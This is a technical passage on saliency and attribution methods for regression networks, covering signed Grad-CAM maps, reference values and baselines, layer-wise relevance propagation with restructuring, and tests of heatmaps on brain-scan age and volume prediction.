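Sun and colleagues also divided each person's heatmap by its maximum before comparing groups. Women had higher values than men in the precuneus and several other regions, which they interpret as a sign that connectivity there is more sensitive to age in women. But after this rescaling, a statistical test could find a difference between the groups even if a region contributes the same amount in both. Suppose a region adds 2 years in both sexes, while the strongest region adds 4 years in women and 8 in men. After rescaling, the first region scores 0.5 in women and 0.25 in men.

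### Signs, paired maps and absolute values

There are several ways to keep region B visible. To compare them, we can add to the first person's scan a region C in which one channel adds 8 years and another subtracts 8. Region C has no net effect, so the prediction is still 30 and the true contributions still add up to −5. We assume that regions A and B each get their value from a single channel.

| Version of the map | Region A | Region B | Region C | Sum |
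|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with ReLU | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Signed, without ReLU | 10 | −15 | 0 | −5 |
| Second map, for the negated output | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Absolute value of each cell's total | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Absolute value of each channel's term | 10 | 15 | 16 | 41 |

Keeping the sign is the simplest remedy and the only one that preserves the sum in a single map. The colour scale then has to be centred on zero, because ordinary rescaling from 0 to 1 would turn −15 into 0 and 10 into 1, and give regions with no effect 0.6. The scale should also be the same for every image, so that a given colour always represents the same number of years.

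*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) used signed Grad-CAM maps to explain networks that predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how authentic people would find AI-generated images. Red marks regions that raise the prediction, and blue marks regions that lower it. The values in these maps don't add up to the predicted rating, because the part of each network that produces the rating has two hidden layers. The researchers also removed feature maps whose absence improved accuracy on the images they wanted to explain, so the heatmaps describe the trimmed networks rather than the original ones.

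Their main finding was that different architectures generally produced quite different heatmaps, even when they predicted the ratings about equally well. One network's heatmap is therefore weak evidence about what people look at. The heatmaps could still be faithful to the networks, since two networks can reach similar answers from different parts of an image.

The second remedy is to compute another map for $-\hat y$, just as negated gradients give a second map for a classifier. The two maps are the positive and negative halves of $M$, so together they keep all its information. They must share a scale, because if the software rescales each one separately, the 10 years in region A and the 15 years in region B both become 1.

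Absolute values show that region B mattered more than region A, but not that one raised the output and the other lowered it. Taking the absolute value of each channel's term before adding the terms also makes region C the brightest part of the map, even though it has no net effect. Making the gradients positive causes the same problem. Eshghi and colleagues report that a method of this kind, Abs-CAM, improved deletion and insertion scores, but a map for a regression network also has to distinguish regions that raise the output from regions that lower it.

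Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, took the absolute value only after adding up each cell's total, which is the safer order. Their network took images of simulated sheets of glass and predicted how far each sheet could stretch before breaking. They averaged the heatmaps over 64 shifted and flipped copies of each image. In sheets that broke early, the heatmap's peak tended to lie close to where the first bond broke, although the network had never been given that location. This is encouraging evidence that the network had found the weak spot, but the match got worse for stronger sheets. The absolute value also hides whether a bright region raised or lowered the predicted strength, which is the most useful detail.

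The choice of layer is harder to justify. Font-Clos and colleagues used a 4 by 4 grid from the last block of layers to locate the break. They also tried finer grids when comparing heatmaps with structural defects in the glass, and the correlation was highest for a 32 by 32 grid from the first block. Early feature maps respond to local patterns, so a heatmap from that block might match the defects regardless of the weights Grad-CAM gives the channels. Randomising the later layers would help test this.

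### Outputs with several numbers

A network that predicts a position or a rotation outputs several numbers, and each has its own gradient. Grad-CAM needs a single gradient, so there must either be one heatmap per number or a stated formula $s$ that combines the numbers into one. By the chain rule, the map for $s$ before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the separate maps:

$$M^{s}_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial s}{\partial \hat y_m}\,M^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

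If $s$ is the sum of the outputs, every weight is 1. If $s$ is the length of the output vector, each weight is that output divided by the length. The choice of $s$ determines which effects cancel. For example, a region that raises one output by 3 and lowers another by 3 vanishes from the map of their sum but stands out in the map of their difference.

*Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) states explicitly that its Grad-CAM target is the sum of all 1,296 values in the network's 36 by 36 output grid. The heatmap therefore explains the total. If a region shifts the pattern from one side of the grid to the other without changing the total, the heatmap doesn't show that effect.

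Font-Clos and colleagues made separate maps for the two coordinates of the point where the first bond would break, training one network to predict the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. The ReLU would be especially arbitrary here, because measuring from the right edge instead of the left reverses the sign of every gradient. They combined the two heatmaps into a field of arrows and report that the arrows point towards the break. But their formula takes absolute values, so neither component of an arrow can be negative. Every arrow would therefore have to point into the same quadrant, whereas arrows that converge on a point from all sides would need signed maps.

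The hardest case comes from *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (Govi, Sapienza and colleagues, 2023), which studied EfficientPose. This network estimates an object's position and orientation from a photograph, with three numbers for each. In the standard dataset, the objects sit on a board surrounded by printed markers, and the researchers suspected that the network was using the markers to estimate orientation.

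The part of EfficientPose that predicts rotation has several convolutional layers and a refinement step, so there is no obvious layer to use for Grad-CAM. Govi and colleagues joined the feature maps of three layers. Consecutive layers carry much of the same signal, so the heatmap may count it more than once. They also replaced each channel's average gradient with the square root of the sum of its squared gradients, so that opposite gradients could not cancel, and took the absolute value of each channel's term. The resulting heatmap shows where the network is sensitive, but a region whose channels cancel out, like region C, would still look important.

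Govi and colleagues' formula also treats the rotation as one number, although it has three components. If the software adds the components before taking the gradient, opposite effects on two of them cancel, which the squares were meant to prevent. The sum also depends on the choice of axes. They call their version an ideal generalisation of Grad-CAM, but they don't compare it with separate maps for the three components.

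The heatmaps highlighted the markers for two of the three objects tested. As a more direct check, the researchers covered the markers with black squares, and the share of correct poses for a toy ape fell from 87.7% to 1.6%. This drop doesn't prove that the network relied on the markers. A second network, trained only on images with the black squares, couldn't have learned to rely on the markers, yet its share of correct poses fell from 88.5% to 0% when it was tested on the original images. Both networks clearly depended on the background, but part of the first network's drop may reflect how unfamiliar the altered images were.

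## Explaining a prediction against a reference value

When a network predicts that someone is 80 years old, a user might ask why it didn't predict 60, or why it didn't predict 10. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that these questions have different answers and that users should specify which one they are asking. The number the prediction is compared with, here 60 or 10, is called the reference value. Classifiers need one less because the boundary between classes already provides a comparison, such as "cat" against "no cat".

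Letzgus and colleagues also want the explanation to keep the prediction's unit. If the prediction is a price, for example, shares in dollars are useful in themselves, provided that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value. You can multiply almost any heatmap by a constant to get the right sum, but the researchers doubt that the result would show what each region contributed.

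The main example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. One person bids 1,100 and another bids 900, so the price is 1,100. If the price is measured from zero, both bidders deserve credit, because the price would still have been 900 without the first. Their Shapley values, which average each bidder's contribution over the two possible orders of arrival, are 650 and 450.

Now suppose the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't accept less. We then need to explain why the price is 100 above that value. The second bidder contributed nothing to that difference, so the shares are 100 and 0.

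A classifier that predicts whether the price exceeds 1,000 wouldn't answer the seller's question. Many functions cross 1,000 at the same point but differ beyond it. For example, $P$ and $P^2/1000$ both equal 1,000 when the price $P$ is 1,000, but when $P$ is 1,100 they exceed 1,000 by 100 and 210 respectively.

### Reference values and baseline inputs

Many attribution methods explain a prediction relative to a baseline input instead of a reference value. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the contribution of input $x_i$ relative to a baseline $x'_i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is gradient times input if the baseline is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every additive method of this kind has a baseline, even if the user never chose one.

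Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained a small network on climate simulations to estimate the global mean temperature, without year-to-year fluctuations, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction against four baseline maps:

| Baseline map | Network's output | Difference to explain | Regions that contributed most |
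|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | About 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

The Himalayas were important for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the Earth isn't at 0°C. Mamalakis and colleagues used two methods, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values. The methods gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline, so the researchers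 warn that methods may appear to disagree only because their baselines differ. However, their network was close to linear, and methods may disagree more on a deep image network.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the inputs were prepared. If they were standardised by subtracting their mean, zero is the average state, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. This is often easier to interpret, although the average state may never occur in reality.

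Many faces could lead a network to predict 60, so a reference value doesn't determine a single baseline. Letzgus and colleagues warn that choosing one baseline can bias the explanation, while averaging over many takes a lot of computation. Another option is to keep the original baseline and explain $\max(0, \hat y - \tilde y)$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\tilde y$ the reference value. This ignores changes below the reference value, but it works only if $\tilde y$ lies between zero and the prediction.

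### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map for every reference value

To ask Grad-CAM "why 80 and not 60?", the obvious approach is to explain the difference $g = \hat y - \tilde y$ instead of $\hat y$. But $\tilde y$ is a constant, so

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial \tilde y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

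Changing the reference value doesn't change the gradients, the channel weights $\alpha_k$ or the feature maps. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map for "why 80 and not 60?" and "why 80 and not 10?". It also produces that map for "why 80 and not 95?", where the answer should explain why the prediction is below the reference value.

HiResCAM has the same problem because it also multiplies activations by gradients. In the auction, the gradient is 1 for the highest bid and 0 for the other, so gradient times input gives shares of 1,100 and 0 whatever the reference value is. Explaining $\max(0, \hat y - \tilde y)$ doesn't help either, because it has the same gradient as $\hat y$ whenever the prediction is above the reference value.

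Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, tried to build the comparison into Grad-CAM by taking the gradient of a loss. For regression they used the squared error between the prediction and the reference value:

$$\frac{\partial (\hat y - \tilde y)^2}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = 2(\hat y - \tilde y)\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The factor $2(\hat y - \tilde y)$ is the same for every cell and channel, so it scales the map and reverses its sign if the reference value is above the prediction, but it can't change the relative importance of regions. With a classifier, the method can produce a new pattern because the loss combines the gradients of several class scores.

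Prabhushankar and colleagues nevertheless show different maps for reference values of 0.75 and 1, using a photograph of a lighthouse whose quality a network rated at 0.58. The maps probably differ because this network rates an image patch by patch, and they displayed the maps without rescaling them. If the loss compares each patch's rating with the reference value, the factor varies between patches. Within a patch, the reference value can still change only the pattern's strength and sign.

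In networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM has one built-in reference value, the output bias. You could fix this bias at a meaningful number during training. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) did this for a different attribution method in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*. They trained networks to predict age from brain scans and set the output bias to the average age in their sample, about 57 years. They interpret positive attribution values as evidence for an above-average age and negative values as evidence for a below-average one.

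This solution takes little work if you need only one reference value, but a second would require another network. It also sets only the total of the map's cells, so a brain region that looks average for the sample won't necessarily get a value of zero.

A more flexible option is to subtract the feature maps of a reference image before multiplying by the channel weights. In the same type of network, the cells would then add up to the difference between the predictions for the two images. But this is not standard Grad-CAM, and the map would depend on which reference image you chose.

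### How relevance propagation divides the output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method that Hofmann and colleagues used. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

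$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{b_k + \sum_{i} z_{ik}}\,R_k.$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias of neuron $k$. In the simplest version, $z_{jk}$ is the activation $a_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{jk}$. If a neuron has a relevance of 12 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, it passes 9 to the first and 3 to the second.

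Without biases, every layer has the same total relevance, so the relevance values of the pixels add up to the output. Letzgus and colleagues need this conservation property to keep the unit. Biases absorb some of the relevance. If the neuron in the example had a bias of 2, it would pass on only 6 and 2, and the remaining 4 would go to the bias. Some versions leave the bias out of the formula to preserve the total.

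In a ReLU network, the simplest version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input. A common variant, LRP-γ, gives positive weights more influence by using $z_{jk} = a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(w_{jk}, 0))$. According to Letzgus and colleagues, larger values of γ give less noisy heatmaps that are closer to Shapley values.

The auction shows how this works. A small network can calculate the higher of two positive bids from three ReLU neurons, writing $\rho$ for the ReLU:

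$$y = \tfrac12\rho(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12\rho(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\rho(x_2 - x_1).$$

When the bids are 1,100 and 900, the neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0 and contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the price. If γ is very large, LRP divides the 1,000 between the bidders in proportion to their bids, as 550 and 450, and assigns the 100 to the first bidder. The totals are 650 and 450, the same as the Shapley values.

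To explain the price against 1,000, you might subtract 1,000 from the output bias. The output is then 100, but the share of each neuron in the last hidden layer is still

$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_j}{y - \tilde y}\,(y - \tilde y) = a_j w_j.$$

The bidders keep their 650 and 450, and −1,000 goes to the bias. If the rule ignores the bias, the shares shrink proportionally to 59 and 41. The total is then right, but the second bidder gets 41 for a bid the seller would have refused.

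A baseline of zero can also hide parts of an image, because LRP usually assigns no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. Hofmann and colleagues faced this problem when they studied tiny fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels, which they expected to have zero intensity in one type of brain scan. They enlarged the outlines by one or two voxels (3D pixels) to include relevance at the edges.

### Retraining or restructuring the network

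LRP depends on both a network's output and how the network calculates it, so two networks that compute the same function can have different LRP heatmaps. Letzgus and colleagues use this to build in a reference value in two ways.

One way to explain a prediction against a reference value is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict $\hat y - \tilde y$ for images whose predictions fall in a chosen range around the reference value. The researchers recommend freezing the output bias, because training could otherwise shift the bias and leave the heatmap unchanged. Retraining works for almost any architecture, but it needs suitable training data. The heatmap also explains the surrogate rather than the original network, and the surrogate may learn a shortcut that the original didn't use or lose one that it did.

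Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict the energy of molecules, then retrained it with a different reference value. The two versions were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the first version predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the second predicted 2.46.

The second approach, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing the function they compute. It starts by finding reference activations $\tilde a_j$ for the last hidden layer that satisfy $\sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y$. The difference to explain is then

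$$y - \tilde y = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\,w_j + b.$$

Many sets of reference activations satisfy this condition. The researchers choose one by "flooding", which sets $\tilde a_j = \max(a_j - t, 0)$ and adjusts $t$ until the condition holds. When $t$ is positive, $a_j - \tilde a_j$ is the smaller of $a_j$ and $t$, so flooding in effect caps every activation at $t$. The idea is that large activations represent coarse effects, such as being an adult, while small ones represent finer differences.

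In the auction, the condition holds at $t = 100$. The activations of 2,000 and 200 both fall to 100, so each of these neurons now contributes 50. With a large γ, LRP gives the first bidder 27.5 from the first neuron and 50 from the second, and gives the second bidder 22.5. This is closer to the correct answer than rescaling, but it isn't exact:

| Method | Shares against 0 | Shares against 1,000 |
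|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 650 and 450 | 100 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1,100 and 0 | 1,100 and 0 |
| LRP with a new output bias | 650 and 450 | 650 and 450 |
| LRP with rescaled shares | 650 and 450 | 59 and 41 |
| LRP after restructuring | 650 and 450 | 77.5 and 22.5 |

One more step is necessary before LRP can continue downwards. Each neuron in the last hidden layer now computes a ReLU minus a constant, and the usual LRP rules don't cover this. The researchers replace it with three ordinary ReLUs:

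$$\rho(z) - \tilde a = \rho(z - \tilde a) + \rho(-z) - \rho(\tilde a - z).$$

The two sides are equal for every $z$. For example, if $z = 1$ and $\tilde a = 3$, the left side is $1 - 3 = -2$ and the right side is $0 + 0 - 2 = -2$. Restructuring therefore needs no training, but the network has to end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, possibly with average pooling between them.

Restructuring the layers above a convolutional layer doesn't help Grad-CAM. The gradient at that layer depends only on the function the later layers compute, and restructuring changes this function only by a constant.

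### Tests against Shapley values

Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five small tabular datasets. Each had at most 13 input variables, few enough to calculate Shapley values for comparison. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each dataset and measured the mean squared error between the LRP shares and the Shapley values. An error of 1 corresponds to random shares with the correct total. With the reference value halfway between the output for an all-zero input and the highest output, the errors were:

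| Dataset | Rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of eight numbers | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear function | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman (a nonlinear formula) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston house prices | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all datasets and reference values, the error was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with rescaling, and 17% lower with retraining. The improvement was consistent but modest, and for the house prices with a high reference value, the error was still 0.61 after restructuring.

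The researchers also found a larger advantage in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. They suggest that a large network can spread a coarse effect over many small activations, which flooding wrongly treats as fine effects. This could be a problem for image networks, which often have hundreds or thousands of channels in their last layers.

### Age predictions from faces

For images, Letzgus and colleagues provide only examples. They added a 256-neuron ReLU layer and a linear layer to a pretrained VGG-16 and trained the network to predict age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. They explained its predictions for three people, aged 1, 50 and 96, against reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years.

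For the 96-year-old, almost the whole face counted towards a high age against a reference value of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did against one of 80. The 50-year-old's heatmap had no strong values against a reference of 40. The baby's hat became more important as the reference value rose. The researchers suggest that the network may have mistaken it for white hair, but they didn't test this by removing the hat.

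These heatmaps look sensible, but the tests against Shapley values included only predictions above the reference value. For predictions below it, the researchers used a modified flooding formula that treats positive and negative weights differently. They didn't test this version, which produced all three of the baby's heatmaps.

Second, they used a rule in the convolutional layers that passes relevance only through positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues warn that this rule discards the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence, which often matters in regression. They compared LRP rules on a small network that forecasts a chaotic system with three variables. The correlation with gradient times input was 0.95 for the signed results of two other LRP rules, but 0.68 for a version with the positive-only rule in one layer. In the face network, for instance, a region that suppressed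 a wrinkle detector would get no relevance for doing so.

### Explaining one range of predictions at a time

*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) divides the prediction into ranges. With 25-year ranges, a prediction of 60 years becomes 25 + 25 + 10, and only the final 10 matters for explaining why the prediction is above 50.

This makes no difference for Grad-CAM. The first two parts have already reached their maximum, so their gradients are zero, and the last part has the same gradient as the whole prediction. Integrated gradients can separate the ranges because its path from the baseline passes through lower predictions. LRP can't separate them, so the researchers train a surrogate for the top of the network that predicts each part directly from the activations below. As with other retraining, the surrogate may use different features from the original.

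They tested the method on a network that places handwritten digits on a continuous scale. In a deletion test, they replaced pixels with those of another digit from the relevant part of the scale. The score, which measures how far the resulting curves depart from a straight line, improved by 51% for LRP and 7% for integrated gradients. On tables of California house prices, it improved by only 2.5% for LRP.

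They also explained a face-age network's predictions for people it judged to be over 77. Against a reference value of 77, the eyes still raised the predicted age on average, but the mouth lowered it, which the ordinary LRP heatmap had hidden. As a check, they covered each region with the same part of an average face. Covering the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age and covering the mouth often raised it, which supports the signs in the heatmap. But the average face looked much younger than 77, so the experiment doesn't directly test the comparison with that age.

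In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) use an image generator to alter a face until the network predicts the reference value, then look at what changed. This avoids dividing up the prediction. For one person with a predicted age of 20, the main change needed to reach 40 was an added earring. To reach 60, the generator also changed the jaw and neck, thinned the hair and added wrinkles.

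Such changes may partly reflect what the generator associates with age, so Ha and Bender tested one of them directly. They had noticed that the generator often added glasses to raise the network's age prediction for young people. When they used a separate image editor to add glasses to people in several photographs, the predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case.

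## Tests on regression networks where the signal's location is known

Adding glasses to a face can show that one feature affects a prediction, but not whether a heatmap has missed something else. Testing that requires a task where researchers know in advance which part of the image holds the answer. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, built such tasks from the brain scans of 45,760 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their results affect a lot of published work, because a review they cite found that the two most common methods in brain imaging were Grad-CAM and its close relatives, with 23 applications, and LRP, with 5.

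### Tying a target to one brain region

Predicting the volume of a single structure, such as the hippocampus, would not be a clear test of the heatmaps. People with large brains tend to have a large hippocampus, so a network could estimate its volume from the rest of the scan. If the heatmap highlighted other regions, it would be unclear whether the heatmap was wrong or the network had used those regions.

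Siegel and colleagues changed the target rather than the scans. For each structure, they collected measurements of other structures and used principal component analysis to find what these had in common, such as overall brain size. They then used linear regression to predict the target from those components and subtracted the prediction. The corrected target should depend mainly on local anatomy. They made ten of these targets: four volumes, two average intensities, two cortical thicknesses and two cortical areas.

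To check the correction, they blanked out the relevant region and trained new networks on the altered scans. A network trained on whole scans explained 74% of the variance (R² = 0.74) in the corrected intensity of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, while one trained on scans without the pallidum explained none. R² fell to 0.04 or less for nine of the ten targets, but only to 0.31 for the tenth, the volume of the brain stem.

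The paper is inconsistent about how much tissue the researchers blanked out, giving a margin around the region of 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the test can't rule out that some of the signal lies just outside the region.

There is also a more basic problem. The test shows that a network needs the region, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose that hippocampal volume is $H = G + L$, where $G$ reflects overall brain size and $L$ is local variation, independent of $G$ and with the same variance. The corrected target is then

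$$L = H - G.$$

A network given only the rest of the brain can compute $G$, but $G$ alone does not help predict $L$, so its R² is 0. A network given only the hippocampus can reach an R² of 0.5. A network given the whole scan can subtract $G$ from $H$ and reach 1. This last network passes the masking test perfectly, although half of its accuracy depends on tissue outside the hippocampus.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and call such outside information a suppressor variable. They argue that heatmaps for medical use should still prioritise the regions directly related to the target. That may make a heatmap more useful to a doctor, but a faithful heatmap has to include the rest of the brain if the network uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same objection to synthetic datasets in general, that knowing which features determine the label doesn't guarantee that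 the network uses them.

### Four stages and three scores

The corrected targets are the first of four stages, which become progressively more realistic. The main experiments used a 3D version of ResNet-50.

| Stage | What the network predicts | Where the signal should be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One corrected measurement | The measured region |
| 2 | An "artificial disease", defined as one corrected measurement being high and another low | The two measured regions |
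| 3 | The volume of white matter lesions | Each person's own lesions, as outlined by software |
| 4 | Age | Not known; compared with 17 regions that earlier research linked to ageing |

The fourth stage measures plausibility, since a network may predict age from regions that aren't on the list.

Before scoring a heatmap from a brain scan, the researchers took absolute values, smoothed the map slightly and removed everything below its 99th percentile. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the remaining heatmap that falls inside the correct region:

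$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{region}} |R_i|}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}.$$

For the first two stages, they widened the region by 2 mm to include its boundary.

The true positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the correct region ranks among the top three in the brain. The false positive rate is the percentage in which tissue more than 2 cm from the region has heatmap values above the 99th percentile of those within 2 cm. This definition is cautious and remains valid whichever masking margin the researchers used.

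Because of the absolute values, none of these scores can tell whether a heatmap correctly shows a region raising or lowering the prediction.

### What the heatmaps found

The most accurate method was SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the output is to each voxel. Ordinary gradients with respect to the input are often noisy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages the results over many repetitions:

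$$S_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x+\varepsilon_j}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in repetition $j$, and Siegel and colleagues used 20 repetitions. Unlike Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad gives every voxel its own value.

The supplement lists results for eight of the corrected targets and omits the brain stem and the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). The LRP column uses the α2β1 rule, one of the standard options in the software.

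| Target | Region found: Grad-CAM, last layer | Region found: Grad-CAM, earlier layer | Region found: SmoothGrad | False positives: LRP | False positives: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 71% | 90% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Putamen intensity | 0% | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Caudate volume | 84% | 8% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Hippocampus volume | 6% | 65% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0% | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |
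| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 14% | 0% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 68% | 4% | 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus area | 61% | 18% | 99% | 22% | 2% |

On average, Grad-CAM at the last layer found the region in 38% of cases and SmoothGrad in 99%. LRP's false positive rate averaged 54%, compared with 4% for SmoothGrad. These differences are too large for scoring details to explain. The colours in the paper's main figure are less informative because the researchers rescaled each row from the worst method to the best, which hides how far apart the methods were.

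Gradient times input also performed well. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad partly because gradient times input uses a baseline of zero, which they say represents tissue outside the brain or a scanning artefact. But they standardised the scans before training, so zero represents a voxel of average intensity, which may still be an odd baseline.

### Why Grad-CAM missed the regions

The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM suits photographs, where a network combines edges and shapes into large objects by its last layer. A white matter lesion is a patch of unusually bright voxels, which early layers could detect on their own. They also point out that the last layer's grid can be too coarse to show small structures.

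At the last layer, the error that gradient averaging causes in many Grad-CAM heatmaps can't explain the problem here. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, so averaging the gradients there changes nothing. The problem must therefore come from the ReLU, the coarse grid, or the way the software enlarges that grid to the size of the brain.

The ReLU probably caused some of the misses. The networks predicted standardised targets, so a person with a small caudate should get a negative prediction, and the ReLU zeroes the heatmap cells that lowered the prediction. Taking absolute values afterwards can't restore them. But this should mostly affect people with below-average values, so it can hardly explain why Grad-CAM never found the putamen.

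The coarse grid is a more likely cause. A standard ResNet-50 shrinks an image by a factor of 32 before its last layer, so at a resolution of 1 mm each grid cell is about 3 cm wide. The pallidum and putamen lie side by side and can fall into the same cell. Enlarging the grid puts the peak near the centre of that cell, and a small offset can push the correct region out of the top three.

All the scans are aligned to the same template, so the offset would be similar for everyone. That could explain why Grad-CAM found the pallidum in 71% of cases and its neighbour in none. The researchers could test this by shifting every scan by half a cell and checking whether the hit rates change.

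Siegel and colleagues reject low resolution as the explanation, because finer maps from earlier layers did worse. The average hit rate fell from 38% at the last layer to 23%, 14% and 2.5% at successively earlier layers. With about 100 regions in the ranking, 2.5% is no better than chance.

But moving to an earlier layer makes the grid finer and also makes Grad-CAM's averaging inexact, because the gradient now varies across each feature map. These two effects could explain the mixed results. One step back from the last layer, the hit rate rose from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but fell from 84% to 8% for the caudate. Running HiResCAM at the same layers would help separate the two effects, although its maps may be noisy there.

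### Why LRP marked unrelated regions

Siegel and colleagues tested four versions of LRP. In the convolutional layers, two of them passed relevance only through positive contributions. The other two used the α2β1 rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(2\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k.$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts of each contribution. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −1, so its activation is 4, and suppose its relevance is also 4. The basic LRP rule returns 5 and −1. The positive-only rule returns 4 and 0, and α2β1 returns 8 and −4.

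All three results add up to 4, but α2β1 can greatly exaggerate small effects. If the second input contributed only −0.01, the neuron's activation and relevance would be 4.99, and α2β1 would assign −4.99 to that input.

Gradient times input, which amounts to using the basic rule in every layer, did well on the same scans and trained networks. The false positives therefore seem to come from the choice of rules rather than from relevance propagation itself. Siegel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suspect that discarding or reducing negative effects helps outline objects in photographs but gives the wrong attributions in regression.

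In the first layer, two of the four versions used a "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among the voxels under a filter regardless of their intensity. This lowered the false positive rate for all eight targets, from an average of 54% to 36% with α2β1 and from 56% to 42% with the positive-only rule. Very bright or dark voxels may therefore attract too much relevance, which the researchers suggest as another cause of the false positives. But the flat rule also blurs the heatmap, so it could lower isolated peaks even if intensity wasn't the problem.

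These errors could change a medical conclusion. The researchers trained networks to predict age and compared the heatmaps of 142 people with multiple sclerosis to those of matched healthy people. According to LRP and Grad-CAM, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients. This would suggest that the networks wrongly treated the enlarged ventricles common in the disease as a sign of ageing. SmoothGrad and gradient times input gave the opposite result, which would suggest that the networks had learned to discount the enlargement.

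SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and LRP measures contributions, so some disagreement between them is normal. But gradient times input also measures contributions, and it agreed with SmoothGrad. The correct heatmap for this example is unknown. The results on the corrected targets are a reason to trust SmoothGrad and gradient times input more, though these targets are much simpler than age.

### Brain scans or regression?

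Siegel and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between photographs and brain scans. To test this, they ran the same methods on a 2D ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared the heatmaps with 7,769 object outlines. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM now having high relevance mass accuracy and SmoothGrad doing worse.

The ImageNet and brain-scan tests differ in much more than the type of image. The ImageNet network has a separate score for every class, while a regression network has one output that can go up or down. Objects in photographs are often large, which suits a coarse grid. The researchers also kept only the positive values of the ImageNet heatmaps but took the absolute values of the brain-scan heatmaps.

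The two tests measure different things. Comparing a heatmap with an object's outline measures how well the heatmap locates the object, but an ImageNet classifier may well use the background. SmoothGrad could therefore have scored lower on photographs partly because its heatmaps correctly showed the classifier using the background.

The tests with artificial diseases are a better comparison, because they use the same scans and the same architecture with a class label instead of a quantity. SmoothGrad still did better, so the failures aren't limited to networks trained for regression. But this classifier has a single output, positive for patients and negative for healthy people, so its heatmaps have the same problem with signs as those of a regression network.

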